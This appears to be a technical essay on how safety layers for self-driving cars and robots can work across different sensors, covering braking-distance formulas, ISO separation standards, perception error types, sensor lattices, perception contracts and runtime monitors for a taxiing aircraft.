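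A person who walks out at 1.5 m/s reaches the car's path in one second. At 6 m/s (22 km/h), the car covers six metres in that second. It also needs six metres to stop, with the same half-second response and 6 m/s² braking as before. If the person appears at least six metres ahead, the car can stop in time. If they appear closer, the car can hold its speed, and its front will pass before they reach its path.

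At any higher speed, the car can do neither over some range of distances. At 50 km/h, this range is 14 to 23 metres. If the person steps out 18 metres ahead, the car brakes but still hits them at 28 km/h. A safety layer with a grid can therefore limit the car to 22 km/h beside the van, while one with only the object list has no basis for that limit.

The grid doesn't specify how to treat unknown cells. A car that treated every unknown cell as an obstacle could hardly drive down a street, because parked cars, corners and hedges always hide something. The rule for the van works only because it assumes what might come out and how fast. A child running at 3 m/s would reach the car's path in half a second, before the car had begun to brake. In Nav2, the treatment of unknown space is configurable. The Collision Monitor turns unknown costmap cells into obstacle points by default, but the Nav2 documentation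 suggests switching this off for maps with large unknown areas. It also advises caution about using costmaps with the monitor at all, since the monitor normally bypasses them to react faster.

To represent the hidden space, an object list needs another field that outlines the area the sensors have observed and found empty, with the time of the observation. The safety layer can then treat everything outside the outline as unknown. The 2023 edition of ISO 23150 added an interface for free space, and the current version, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), keeps it. AUTOSAR's 2024 specification still follows the 2021 edition, and its object lists cover only potentially moving objects, road features and static objects.

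Other fields in an object list give only partial information about hidden areas. AUTOSAR has a status for tracked objects that are temporarily hidden, so a pedestrian who walks behind a van can stay on the list, but one who was already there when the car arrived is not on it. The safety layer could also calculate the hidden area from the van's bounding box and the sensor positions. However, the bounding box is optional, the calculation would tie the layer to one sensor layout, and a hedge or hill crest that blocks the view may not be on the list.

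### Matching the format to the rule

A rule for following other vehicles works best with an object list because it needs their speeds. If the car ahead is also travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the RSS formula gives a minimum safe gap of 30 metres. A basic occupancy grid contains no speeds, so a safety layer that used one would have to treat the car ahead as stationary and keep a gap of 69 metres, which is impractical in heavy traffic. Elfes points out that cells can store other properties. Speed could be one, but the software would then have to track movement from cell to cell. Rules that depend on the type of object, such as keeping farther from a child than from a pallet, also need a list.

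Points are enough for a simple stop zone around a slow robot, and they arrive with little delay. Rules about hidden areas need a grid or an explicit free-space field.

A grid is also better for obstacles that are hard to classify, such as a mattress on the motorway or a load that has fallen from a lorry, because it only needs evidence that something occupies the cells. An object list can include a mattress, since AUTOSAR's classes include "unknown" and "other", but the perception software must first separate the mattress from the road and identify it as an object. A detector trained mainly on vehicles and people may never do so. Elfes similarly complained that the geometric maps robots used before grids forced software to interpret the data too early.

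The disadvantage is that a sheet of cardboard can occupy the same cells as the mattress. The warehouse robot can stop for both, but the car has to be more selective. It can use an object list for ordinary traffic and a grid to catch obstacles above a certain height that the list misses. The sensor limits how low that height can be. At 69 metres, a mattress 20 centimetres thick spans only 0.17 degrees vertically, and if a lidar's beams are farther apart than that, they may pass above and below it.

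## How sensor error enters a safety rule

A braking rule compares a reported distance with a required one, and the sensor affects both. Measurement errors change the reported distance, and delays increase the required distance because the machine keeps moving until it responds. The rule can leave out the sensor's type, but it must include figures for its measurement error and delay.

### One rule, two sensors

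For a stationary vehicle ahead, the RSS formula adds the distance the car covers during its response time to its braking distance. If the vehicle ahead is moving, the formula subtracts that vehicle's shortest expected braking distance.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car never runs into the vehicle in front if it starts at a safe distance and brakes as the formula assumes whenever the distance becomes unsafe. The proof takes the response time as given, so if engineers set it to 0.5 seconds but the car needs 0.7, the proof does not cover that car. The formula also uses true distances, so the safety layer needs an extra margin for errors in the sensor readings.

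Suppose the example car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards the stopped vehicle. It brakes at 6 m/s² as before and does not accelerate while responding. The table compares two invented sensors.

| | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Total response time | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| Distance covered before braking | 10 m | 14 m |
| Braking distance | 33.3 m | 33.3 m |
| Range error | ± 0.2 m | ± 5% |
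| Reading at which braking must start | 43.5 m | 49.7 m |

With sensor B, the car needs 47.3 metres to stop, but the sensor may overstate distances by 5 per cent, so it may read 49.7 metres when the true distance is 47.3.

Both cars run the same code. At a reading of 46 metres, the car with sensor A does not yet need to brake, while the car with sensor B should already be braking. Sensor B's slower response accounts for 4 metres of the 6.2-metre difference between their braking thresholds. Range error matters more at higher speeds, because the cars must start braking farther away and sensor B's error grows with distance. At 30 m/s, sensor B needs an error margin of 4.8 metres, while sensor A still needs only 0.2 metres.

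### When the sensor cannot detect far enough

A threshold of 43.5 metres is useless if the sensor detects nothing beyond 30. Suppose fog has reduced sensor A's range to that distance. At 20 m/s, the car would detect the stopped vehicle 30 metres ahead, travel 10 metres before braking, and hit it at 46 km/h. The safety layer can prevent this only by limiting the speed beforehand. The highest speed at which the car can stop within a detection range *R* is

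*v* = √(*b*²*ρ*² + 2*bR*) − *bρ*

where *b* is the car's braking and *ρ* its response time. For a range of 30 metres, this gives 58 km/h with sensor A. If sensor B had the same range, its slower response would bring the limit down to 55 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat limited detection range like a view blocked by a building or parked van. The car must assume that something may be in any place it cannot observe, unless that would require another road user to behave unreasonably. This exception keeps traffic moving because a car following another may assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is further ahead. Without that assumption, it would have to leave enough room to stop for a stationary vehicle hidden in front of the one it follows, which in their example is about 45 metres at 30 m/s, even with very hard braking.

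They expect the rules to make a car slow down in fog, because the affected sensor system would classify high speeds as dangerous. This works only if the system detects that its range has fallen. AUTOSAR's optional field for detection range could carry the new figure to the safety layer, but the perception software must first estimate it. If the field still gives 100 metres, the safety layer has no basis for slowing the car.

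### Separation distances for robots near people

Robots that work beside people have a similar rule, in which more of the sensor's properties appear as separate terms. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

*S*<sub>p</sub> = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

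*S*<sub>p</sub> is the protective separation distance, the smallest distance from a person at which the robot can still stop in time.

| Term | What it allows for | Does it depend on the sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| *S*<sub>h</sub> | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | Yes, through the reaction time |
| *S*<sub>r</sub> | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | Yes, through the reaction time |
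| *S*<sub>s</sub> | The robot's movement while braking | No |
| *C* | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | Yes |
| *Z*<sub>d</sub> | Error in the person's measured position | Yes |
| *Z*<sub>r</sub> | Error in the robot's own position | Only on the sensors in its joints |

If the system cannot measure how fast the person is moving, the specification sets the person's speed at a walking pace of 1.6 m/s. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time then adds the 16 centimetres the person walks, plus the distance the robot covers. A sensor that measures the person's speed lets the robot use the actual value, which is usually lower. *S*<sub>p</sub> can therefore depend on which quantities a sensor measures as well as how accurately it measures them.

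Of the terms in the sum, the intrusion allowance *C* depends most on the type of sensor. A light curtain is a row of beams that stops the machine when something interrupts them. For this device, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the formula *C* = 8(*d* − 14), where *d* is the detection capability in millimetres, roughly the size of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with a capability of 14 millimetres needs no allowance, and one with 30 millimetres needs 128 millimetres. The formula does not suit a depth camera, which monitors a volume instead of a flat field. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) leaves *C* out for its camera and includes the camera's depth error in *Z*<sub>d</sub>. The sum has the same form for both devices, but an engineer has to know the type of sensor to fill in the terms.

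The formula appeared in ISO/TS 15066, which was a separate specification until ISO (2025) incorporated most of its requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the separation formulas are now in a binding annex.

For the positioning of protective devices, ISO 10218-2 refers to the 2010 edition of another standard, ISO 13855. ISO (2024) withdrew that edition when it published a new one, but a dated reference still points to the old text. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new general formula as

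*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

Here *K* is the approach speed and *T* is the response time of the whole system. *D*<sub>DS</sub> covers how far someone can reach past the protective device, as *C* did in the older version. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, engineers must now also consider supplemental distances that depend on the application.

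The new edition matters for the warehouse robot because ISO 10218-2 does not cover hazards from a robot's movement around a building. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855* (2024) lists a calculation for mobile machines among its main changes, for use when a person's direction of approach is unknown. For this robot, braking matters more than sensing. It takes 1.5 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s, and a person walking towards it covers 2.4 metres in that time. Doubling its braking from 1 to 2 m/s² would shorten the separation distance by almost 1.8 metres, while cutting its reaction time by 0.3 seconds would shorten it by 0.9 metres.

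### The formula with measured errors

Bricher and Müller applied the ISO/TS 15066 formula to four kinds of neural network that used the same depth camera. The networks located a person by drawing a box around the body, outlining the body, estimating joint positions, or outlining individual body parts. The robot slowed to a speed at which contact should not injure the person, so Bricher and Müller left its stopping distance out of the formula.

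To measure the delay, the researchers had the robot's controller flash a light bulb and timed how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the flash came just after the camera had captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. At walking speed, the delays increased the separation distance by up to 1.4 metres. To measure position errors, the researchers compared the networks' output with measurements from a motion-capture system that tracked markers on a person's body. When the person was within four metres of the camera, the methods that located body parts were accurate in depth to about 15 centimetres. At six metres, the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre.

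In the final test, the robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked nearby. The network that outlined body parts gave the shortest cycle time despite its long delay. The cycle was over 15 per cent shorter than with a commercial laser scanner. The paper attributes this difference to the scanner's conservative intrusion allowance.

The comparison probably favours the networks. Bricher and Müller calculated their error bounds by adding one standard deviation to the average error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in six exceeds that bound. The network that drew boxes also failed to detect people in certain poses, and the formula has no term for undetected people. Bricher and Müller present their work as a feasibility study, not a system ready for use.

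Engineers can also solve the formula for the robot's speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that combines the intrusion allowance and position errors in a single minimum distance. It uses a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking of 2.5 m/s² and a minimum distance of 25 centimetres. With these settings and a person 1.5 metres away walking towards the robot, the speed limit is 1.02 m/s. An extra 10 centimetres of position error lowers the limit to 0.93 m/s, while an extra 0.1 seconds of delay instead lowers it to 0.81 m/s.

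### Which errors a margin can cover

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish four types of perception error. The system may miss an object, report one that does not exist, measure an object's position or speed inaccurately, or misinterpret what it has detected, such as the colour of a traffic light. A distance margin can cover small measurement errors, but it cannot compensate for a vehicle the system missed or a red light it reported as green.

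"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" classifies sensing errors by their effect on safety. A safety-critical miss makes a dangerous situation look safe, and a safety-critical ghost makes a safe situation look dangerous. The usual causes are missing a real object or detecting one that isn't there, but a large measurement error can have either effect. The target is one such mistake per billion hours of driving, which a vote among several subsystems is meant to achieve.

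They judge less serious errors by how much worse the car drives as a result. Let *s* be the true state of the surroundings and *ŝ* the state that the perception system reports. A function *Q*(*s*, *a*) scores how good an action *a* is in state *s*, and the planner π chooses the action with the highest score. The perception system is "probably approximately correct" if

*P*[*Q*(*s*, π(*ŝ*)) ≥ *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − *ε*] ≥ 1 − *δ*

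This means that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the action chosen from the reported state is at most *ε* worse than the best action for the true state. Developers can set several pairs of *ε* and *δ* to allow small mistakes fairly often but large ones only very rarely.

The definition does not refer to sensor type, so it could serve as a performance requirement for any sensor suite. However, it depends on the planner's scoring function, so a suite that meets the requirement with one planner may fail with another that reacts more strongly to small changes. It also depends on the driving data used for the test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using recordings of many human drivers so that developers need not repeat the drives after each update, but those recordings may contain few of the situations in which a new sensor performs badly.

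One of their examples shows why a limit on the error in metres or per cent is not enough. A car travelling at 30 m/s has a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead in its lane and must brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the perception system places the vehicle five metres to the side, an error of less than 3.5 per cent of the distance, the vehicle appears to be beside the road and the car does not brake. A five-metre error along the road would hardly matter, because a vehicle 145 metres away requires braking at 3.1 m/s² instead of 3.0.

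Five metres sideways at that distance corresponds to an angle of only 1.9 degrees. For distant vehicles, accurate direction can therefore matter more than accurate range, which favours cameras and lidar over radar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend measuring sideways position relative to the lane, in lane widths. This reveals the error that matters, but it also requires the system to locate the lane correctly.

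### Errors that matter a second later

Weast proposes that a sensing failure should count only if it could lead to a safety incident, such as a crash. If a sensor misses an object 50 metres off the side of the road, the miss does not count, because the safety rules would have required the same action anyway. Weast also questions whether a sensor has failed if it identifies an object correctly in 59 out of 60 frames.

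This test suits a sensor-agnostic safety layer because it measures every sensor by its effect on the same rules. Developers also don't have to correct thousands of harmless errors. But the result depends on how far into the future they look.

Suppose the car with sensor A is travelling at 20 m/s and a stopped vehicle is 60 metres ahead. The rule does not require braking until the car is 43.5 metres away, so missing the vehicle in one frame changes nothing. If the sensor keeps missing it for a second, the car is 40 metres away when it detects the vehicle, and hits it at 23 km/h. Testing each frame separately would reveal no problem for the first 0.8 seconds.

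A success rate of 59 in 60 also does not show how the misses are distributed. At 60 frames per second, the car travels 33 centimetres during a single missed frame. Sixty misses in a row out of 3,600 frames give the same success rate, but the car travels 20 metres during them. An isolated miss can have a larger effect if the tracker waits for three consecutive detections before it accepts an object. With a radar that produces ten frames per second, a miss in the third frame makes the tracker start again, which delays acceptance by 0.3 seconds, or six metres of travel.

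Small position errors can also become large speed errors. Suppose sensor A measures a vehicle ahead as 0.2 metres too close in one frame and 0.2 metres too far away in the next, a tenth of a second later. Software that calculated the vehicle's speed from those two readings alone would overestimate it by 4 m/s. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s would appear to be travelling at 24 m/s, and with an assumed braking of 8 m/s², the RSS formula would reduce the required gap by 11 metres. Using more frames reduces this error but adds delay. A constant error of 0.2 metres would cancel out in the speed calculation, so the safety layer needs information about how errors vary over time as well as how large they are.

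An object 50 metres to the side may also matter if it is moving. A car on a side road at 50 km/h covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, and the example car travels 72 metres in the same time.

Weast's principle still holds in these cases, because an error that "could lead to a safety incident" may do so later. Developers should therefore compare the car's responses with and without the error over the next several seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that judging single frames can also be too strict. If the system misses a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead and detects it a tenth of a second later, passengers will not notice the difference. The researchers say their definition could be extended to several frames but do not work out the details.

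Weast is less convincing in treating false alarms as mainly a matter of comfort. This depends on the drivers behind keeping a safe distance, and Weast acknowledges that people often follow too closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are right to count braking hard for an object that isn't there as a possible danger at high speed.

### One margin for all sensors, or one for each

To run the same safety layer on many machines, engineers can either give every machine a margin large enough for the worst sensor suite or have each supplier declare its suite's response time, errors and detection range.

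A common margin is simpler to implement and check. If it had to cover both sensors in the example, every car would start braking at 49.7 metres, 6.2 metres earlier than necessary with sensor A. Adding a third sensor, with a response time of one second and an error of 10 per cent, would raise the threshold to 58.7 metres for every car.

In traffic, the extra distance can make the safety layer intervene constantly. Suppose the car with sensor A is following another at 20 m/s, and the vehicle in front can brake at 8 m/s². The car needs a gap of 18.5 metres using its own figures, but 23.4 metres using the common margin for sensors A and B. If other drivers leave about one second between vehicles, which is 20 metres at this speed, the car can keep pace with them using its own figures. With the common margin, its safety layer would repeatedly slow it down, and other drivers would move into the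 longer gap.

Parma and colleagues show how much conservative assumptions can slow a robot. In a 15,000-second simulation, they compared a standard controller, which assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed, with one that also uses the person's acceleration. Under the standard controller, the robot averaged 15 per cent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task, compared with 994 under the other. Part of the difference arose because only the second controller could steer the robot off its path to go around the person. The excess caution also came from assumptions about human movement, so a more accurate position sensor alone would not have removed it.

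Declared margins avoid some of this unnecessary braking, but someone has to measure the figures for each sensor suite and keep them up to date. Robot integrators already have to do part of this work. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2 now requires integrators to document the response times of safety functions and the stopping distances used in separation monitoring.

Understating a sensor's error is dangerous because the safety layer relies on the declared figure. If sensor B's error rises from 5 to 10 per cent in heavy rain but the declared figure stays the same, the car still starts braking at a reading of 49.7 metres. The true distance may by then be only 45.2 metres, and the car would hit the stopped vehicle at 18 km/h. Suppliers therefore need to state the conditions in which their figures hold, as Bricher and Müller did when they limited their error estimates to people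 within six metres of the camera. A figure that covers all weather will be too cautious on a clear day. Updating the figure during the drive would reduce unnecessary braking, but only if the perception software can estimate its own errors reliably.

A safety rule can use shared values for some numbers and measured values for others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the RSS parameters, including how hard the vehicle in front might brake. All cars on the same road can share that assumption because it does not depend on their sensors. The separation formula for robots similarly combines a standard walking speed with measured reaction times and position errors. For a sensor-agnostic safety layer, separating the numbers this way is better than using a single worst-case margin. Even a common margin is safe only for sensor suites shown to be no worse than it assumes, so engineers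 still have to measure every new suite.

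## When one sensor can replace another

An engineer who wants to replace the warehouse robot's lidar with a depth camera and keep the same safety layer needs a requirement to compare the camera's errors and delays with. Researchers have defined interchangeable sensors in three main ways: as sensors that have the same type of output, that distinguish the same situations, or that are good enough for a particular safety rule.

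### The same type of output

Henderson, Shilcrat and Hansen (1983), in *A Fault Tolerant Sensor Scheme*, wanted a robot to keep running after one of its sensors failed. A spare for every sensor would cost too much and take up too much space, so they proposed using sensors that the robot already had. Two cameras and a stereo program, for example, can produce the same kind of data as a laser range finder. The researchers, at the University of Utah, called any such source of data a logical sensor, whether it was a single device or several devices with software. It has four parts:

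- a unique name
- an output vector, which gives the type of each value that the sensor delivers, such as three real numbers for the position of a point on a surface
- one or more alternate subnets, each made up of some inputs and a program that turns them into the output vector
- a selector, which tests the output of one subnet and switches to the next if the test fails

The main example is a range finder that normally uses camera images to find the positions of surface points. If every image-based method fails, the selector switches to a subnet that uses a tactile pad. Both subnets deliver three coordinates, so the software that uses them needs no change.

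A safety layer needs more from a replacement sensor than coordinates. A warehouse robot that switched from cameras to a tactile pad would still receive coordinates, but only after it had touched something.

The Utah researchers themselves illustrated the problem with two cameras. Camera A is accurate to 0.01 per cent and its backup, camera B, to 0.04 per cent. Camera B can replace camera A if the task tolerates an error of 0.05 per cent, but not if it tolerates only 0.03 per cent, even though their outputs have the same type. Camera B might also meet the stricter limit if software improved its accuracy by interpolation, so engineers have to work out the accuracy of the whole chain of sensor and software.

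Henderson and Shilcrat (1984), in *Logical Sensor Systems*, therefore wanted the description of each physical sensor to include features besides its output type, such as accuracy, drift, resolution and range. Each program would have a function that computed the features of its output from those of its inputs. The two authors were encouraged by what had happened in computer graphics. A standard there had hidden everything about an input device except its output type, critics objected to this, and a later concept exposed other important details too.

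Those functions are the difficult part. Henderson and Shilcrat pointed out that some users had only a vague idea of when an algorithm worked well. This is a greater problem with neural networks, because a network that finds pedestrians in images makes errors that depend on the scene as much as on the camera. Another difficulty is that the user simply chooses the 0.03 per cent limit in the Utah scheme.

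Modern object lists have many of the error fields that Henderson and Shilcrat wanted, but two sensors can fill in the same fields and still provide different information about the world.

### The same distinctions

LaValle (2009), in *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces*, compares sensors by the situations they can tell apart. He treats a sensor as a function *h* that assigns a reading to every possible state of the world. The preimage of a reading *y* is the set of all states that would produce it:

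*h*<sup>−1</sup>(*y*) = {*x* | *h*(*x*) = *y*}

For a sensor that measures only the distance straight ahead, the preimage of "two metres" contains every position and heading from which the robot would face something two metres away. Each state produces exactly one reading in this model, so the preimages divide all possible states into groups that do not overlap. This division is called a partition. The sensor cannot distinguish between states in the same group.

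One sensor dominates another if each of its groups fits inside one of the other's groups. Software can then calculate the second sensor's reading from the first's, using a function *g* such that *h*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) = *g*(*h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)). A scanner that measures distance in every direction dominates a sensor that measures only straight ahead, because software can ignore the other directions. Anything built for the weaker sensor would also work with the stronger one if *g* were used as an adapter, although LaValle warns that *g* may be impractical to compute.

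Dominance orders all possible sensors into a structure called the sensor lattice. The top sensor identifies every state exactly, and the bottom one always gives the same reading. The lattice also contains a combination of any two sensors, which can tell two states apart if either sensor can. But in most pairs of sensors, neither dominates the other.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to stop only for a person who is both near and approaching. One sensor reports whether the person is near or far, and another reports whether the person is approaching or moving away. The table shows what the robot must do with each sensor to be safe.

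| True state of the person | Range only | Speed only | Both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, approaching | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Near, moving away | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| Far, approaching | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| Far, moving away | Continue | Continue | Continue |

The two sensors are incomparable, since each distinguishes states that the other cannot. Either is enough for safe operation, but they cause different unnecessary stops. Suppose the robot encounters 100 people during a shift: 5 near and approaching, 15 near and moving away, 40 far and approaching, and 40 far and moving away. It makes 15 unnecessary stops with the range sensor and 40 with the speed sensor. In a corridor where most people walk ahead of the robot, the numbers might be 5, 50, 10 and 35, in the same order. The range sensor would cause 50 unnecessary stops and the speed sensor 10.

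A sensor-agnostic safety layer can handle both cases with a single rule, "stop if the person is near and approaching", provided it treats a missing value as the worst case. If the speed is missing, it treats the person as approaching and stops whenever they are near. If the distance is missing, it treats the person as near and stops whenever they are approaching.

In other tasks, a change of sensor requires a different plan. *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors* (Zhang and Shell, 2020) describes a robot that could be in any of three places and has to reach a charging station without falling down the stairs. A camera, a distance sensor or a short-range lidar is enough, but each requires its own route. A safety layer with a fixed rule can't change its plan to suit the sensor, so a replacement sensor has to work with the existing rule.

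The lattice ranks sensors by how much they reveal about the whole state, including parts a task may not need. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) object to this in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* and instead compare sensors for a given task. They calculate an upper limit on how well any software could perform the task with a particular sensor. For a single decision, the limit depends on how well the robot would do by always taking the same action and on how much information a reading carries about the state.

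Suppose the four states in the table are equally likely and the robot earns a point each time it chooses correctly between stopping and continuing. A robot that never stops is right 75 per cent of the time. If a noisy sensor carries only 0.14 bits of information about the state, the formula shows that the robot can be right at most about 92 per cent of the time, however good its software is. An engineer who needs 99 per cent can therefore reject that sensor before writing any software for it.

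However, the formula cannot show that a sensor is good enough. The range sensor in the table carries a full bit, so the formula gives a limit of 100 per cent. But software using it could choose correctly at most 75 per cent of the time, because the sensor cannot distinguish people who are near and approaching from people who are near and moving away. The scoring also treats a missed stop and an unnecessary stop as equally bad, which is wrong for a safety layer. A designer could score a missed stop much lower, but the result would still be an average over all situations.

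LaValle's partitions also leave out noise, which he adds separately. If a position sensor can be wrong by up to *ε*, a reading of 5 could come from any position between 5 − *ε* and 5 + *ε*, so the preimages of neighbouring readings overlap. Zhang and Shell (2021), in *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred*, include noise in the comparison by using these overlapping sets, which they call covers. A large set means that the sensor cannot tell many states apart, and a large overlap means that it is noisy.

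Noise makes worst-case comparisons much less useful. LaValle gives the example of a detector that sometimes misses an object and sometimes reports one that is not there. Either reading could come from any state, so in the worst case the detector provides no information. Practical person detectors all make both kinds of mistake, so to compare them, engineers need either the probability of each mistake or a way to decide which mistakes matter.

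### Good enough for the rule

Under a perception contract, the safety rule determines which mistakes matter. Nautilus explains the idea with a speedometer that can be wrong by up to 5 miles per hour. A driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 miles per hour below the limit.

Formally, a contract *M* assigns to each true state *x* a set *M*(*x*) of readings that the perception system may report. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require it to meet two conditions:

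- **Conformance:** in every state and every environmental condition that the contract covers, the actual reading belongs to *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** the rest of the system stays safe whichever readings from *M*(*x*) it receives, including the worst ones.

If both correctness and conformance hold, the whole system is safe. Engineers can prove correctness from the control software and a model of how the machine moves, without analysing a neural network. Conformance depends on the actual sensor and perception software, and so far researchers have mostly checked it statistically, on samples.

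Suppose the warehouse robot has to start braking by the time an approaching person is 4 metres away, and its rule is to brake at any reading of 4.3 metres or less. A suitable contract requires readings to be within 0.3 metres of the true distance. The robot then brakes in time, because the reading for a person at 4 metres can't be above 4.3. A lidar accurate to 3 centimetres and a depth camera accurate to 25 centimetres both meet this contract. An ultrasonic sensor with a range of 3 metres does not, because it reports nothing when a person is 3.5 metres away.

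A contract that allows large errors is easier for sensors to meet but may not keep the machine safe, and a safe contract that allows only tiny errors may exclude every real sensor. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, looked for a balance in an early version of the method. They studied a car keeping to its lane and a farm robot following rows of crops. For each state, they centred the set of allowed readings on the perception network's typical output and made the set as large as safety permitted. In some conditions, more than 90 per cent of the network's outputs fell inside the allowed sets, but in others the match was poor.

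A contract also needs to state the conditions it covers. Li and colleagues developed an algorithm that starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows the range until it can prove the system safe or finds a case where the system fails. They tested it on a camera-based system that guides an aircraft to the runway from 2,300 metres away. The algorithm can identify problem conditions, such as a low sun. Li, Ji and colleagues have since extended contracts to cover stability, meaning that the aircraft returns to its intended path after a disturbance.

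*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate statistical model of perception for each environmental condition. A camera that can replace a lidar in a well-lit warehouse may therefore fail to qualify at night, even under the same safety rule.

### The weakest assumption

The robot's 0.3-metre contract is stricter than necessary. If a person is 3 metres away, a reading of 4.2 metres is wrong by 1.2 metres but still makes the robot brake. If the person is 10 metres away, a reading of 20 metres does no harm. The rule only requires a reading of 4.3 metres or less whenever someone is within 4 metres. Researchers call this kind of requirement the weakest assumption, because it is no stricter than safety requires.

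Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, generate it automatically for systems with a finite number of states. They separate the controller and the vehicle's motion from the sensor and the neural network. The two halves exchange only true states, which the sensor observes, and estimates, which the controller receives. The weakest assumption *A* then has the following property for every possible perception component *N*:

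The controller and vehicle are safe with *N* if and only if *N* satisfies *A*.

A perception component therefore satisfies the assumption if and only if it keeps the system safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the assumption without using the sensor or the neural network, so it applies equally to a camera, a lidar or any other source of the same estimates. Li and colleagues point out that they instead fit their contracts to data from a particular perception system.

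Before generating the assumption, the researchers check that the system is safe when every estimate is correct. If it is not, the controller needs fixing first. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Model everything the controller and vehicle could do if the estimates could take any value. Mark each violation of the safety requirement as an error, and hide any events that the assumption will not refer to.
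2. Work backwards from the errors. If the vehicle could go from some state to an error without another estimate in between, mark that state as an error too, because perception can no longer prevent it.
3. Group together the states that the same sequence of visible events could lead to. If a group contains an error, treat the whole group as an error.
4. Allow any sequence that the controller and vehicle could never produce, since there is no reason to restrict it.
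5. Remove the errors. The remaining sequences make up the weakest assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the algorithm to an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line's direction. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction. The simplest version of the model has three positions (left of centre, centre and right of centre) and three headings (left, straight ahead and right), which gives nine possible estimates. For each estimate, the controller commands the aircraft to turn left, go straight or turn right.

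If the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, only a left turn will keep it safe. The assumption permits three estimates in this state:

- right of centre and pointing right, which is correct
- right of centre and pointing straight ahead
- in the centre and pointing right

The last two are wrong, but they also make the controller turn left. If the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, the assumption permits all nine estimates, because a single wrong turn would not violate either limit.

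Developers can test the network against these permitted estimates. They can require it to produce an estimate that leads to a safe command, rather than identify the exact state in every image. The researchers report that their industrial partner uses such specifications to help define requirements for the network.

Like the performance requirement that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, the weakest assumption depends on the software that acts on the estimates. It also depends on the vehicle, since worn brakes could make a previously harmless error dangerous. Engineers would have to generate the assumption again if either changed, even if the sensor stayed the same.

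It also covers only safety. A broken sensor that always reported a person at zero metres would satisfy the warehouse robot's assumption, since the robot would never move. A useful replacement also has to meet a limit on unnecessary stops.

### What the machine can check while running

The full assumption relates each estimate to the true state, which a running machine cannot observe. Engineers can check the assumption during development, because simulations and labelled recordings include the true state. During operation, another sensor might supply the true state in some cases, but engineers would then have to trust that sensor.

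Alternatively, the first step of the algorithm can hide the true states and generate an assumption about estimates alone. A monitor can then check the estimates as they arrive and stop the aircraft when one breaks the permitted sequence. This assumption can never permit more than the full assumption, and for some systems it permits nothing, because no sequence of estimates guarantees safety.

In the taxiing example, the monitor can work without the true state because the model has no randomness. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead. Each estimate determines a command, and each command determines the next position and heading, so the monitor can calculate where the aircraft must be. In the simplest version, the monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach safely.

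The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the model of the aircraft's motion. An aircraft that moved as predictably as the model assumes could follow the centre line with its camera switched off. On a real taxiway, a gust could push the aircraft to a position that the model does not predict, and the proof would no longer apply. Engineers could include wind in the model, but the monitor would then have to allow for several possible positions at once and reject more estimates.

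With 303 possible estimates, the monitor has only 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model of the controller and aircraft, and a laptop generated the monitor in 82 seconds. But the model describes one aircraft on an empty taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of states can grow too fast for this kind of analysis, and a car in traffic would need far more states.

Researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and added the results to the model to find out how often the monitor would stop the aircraft. The monitored aircraft never broke the safety limits, but the probability that the monitor had stopped it approached 100 per cent as the run became longer. This probability rose much more slowly with the more accurate of two networks. When the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, for example, the network gives one of the three permitted estimates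 only about 74 per cent of the time, and the monitor ends the run the other 26 per cent of the time.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) deals with uncertainty by having the network output a set of possible states. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, makes each set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. A safety layer, called a shield, permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. The shield does not require a model of the camera or the network.

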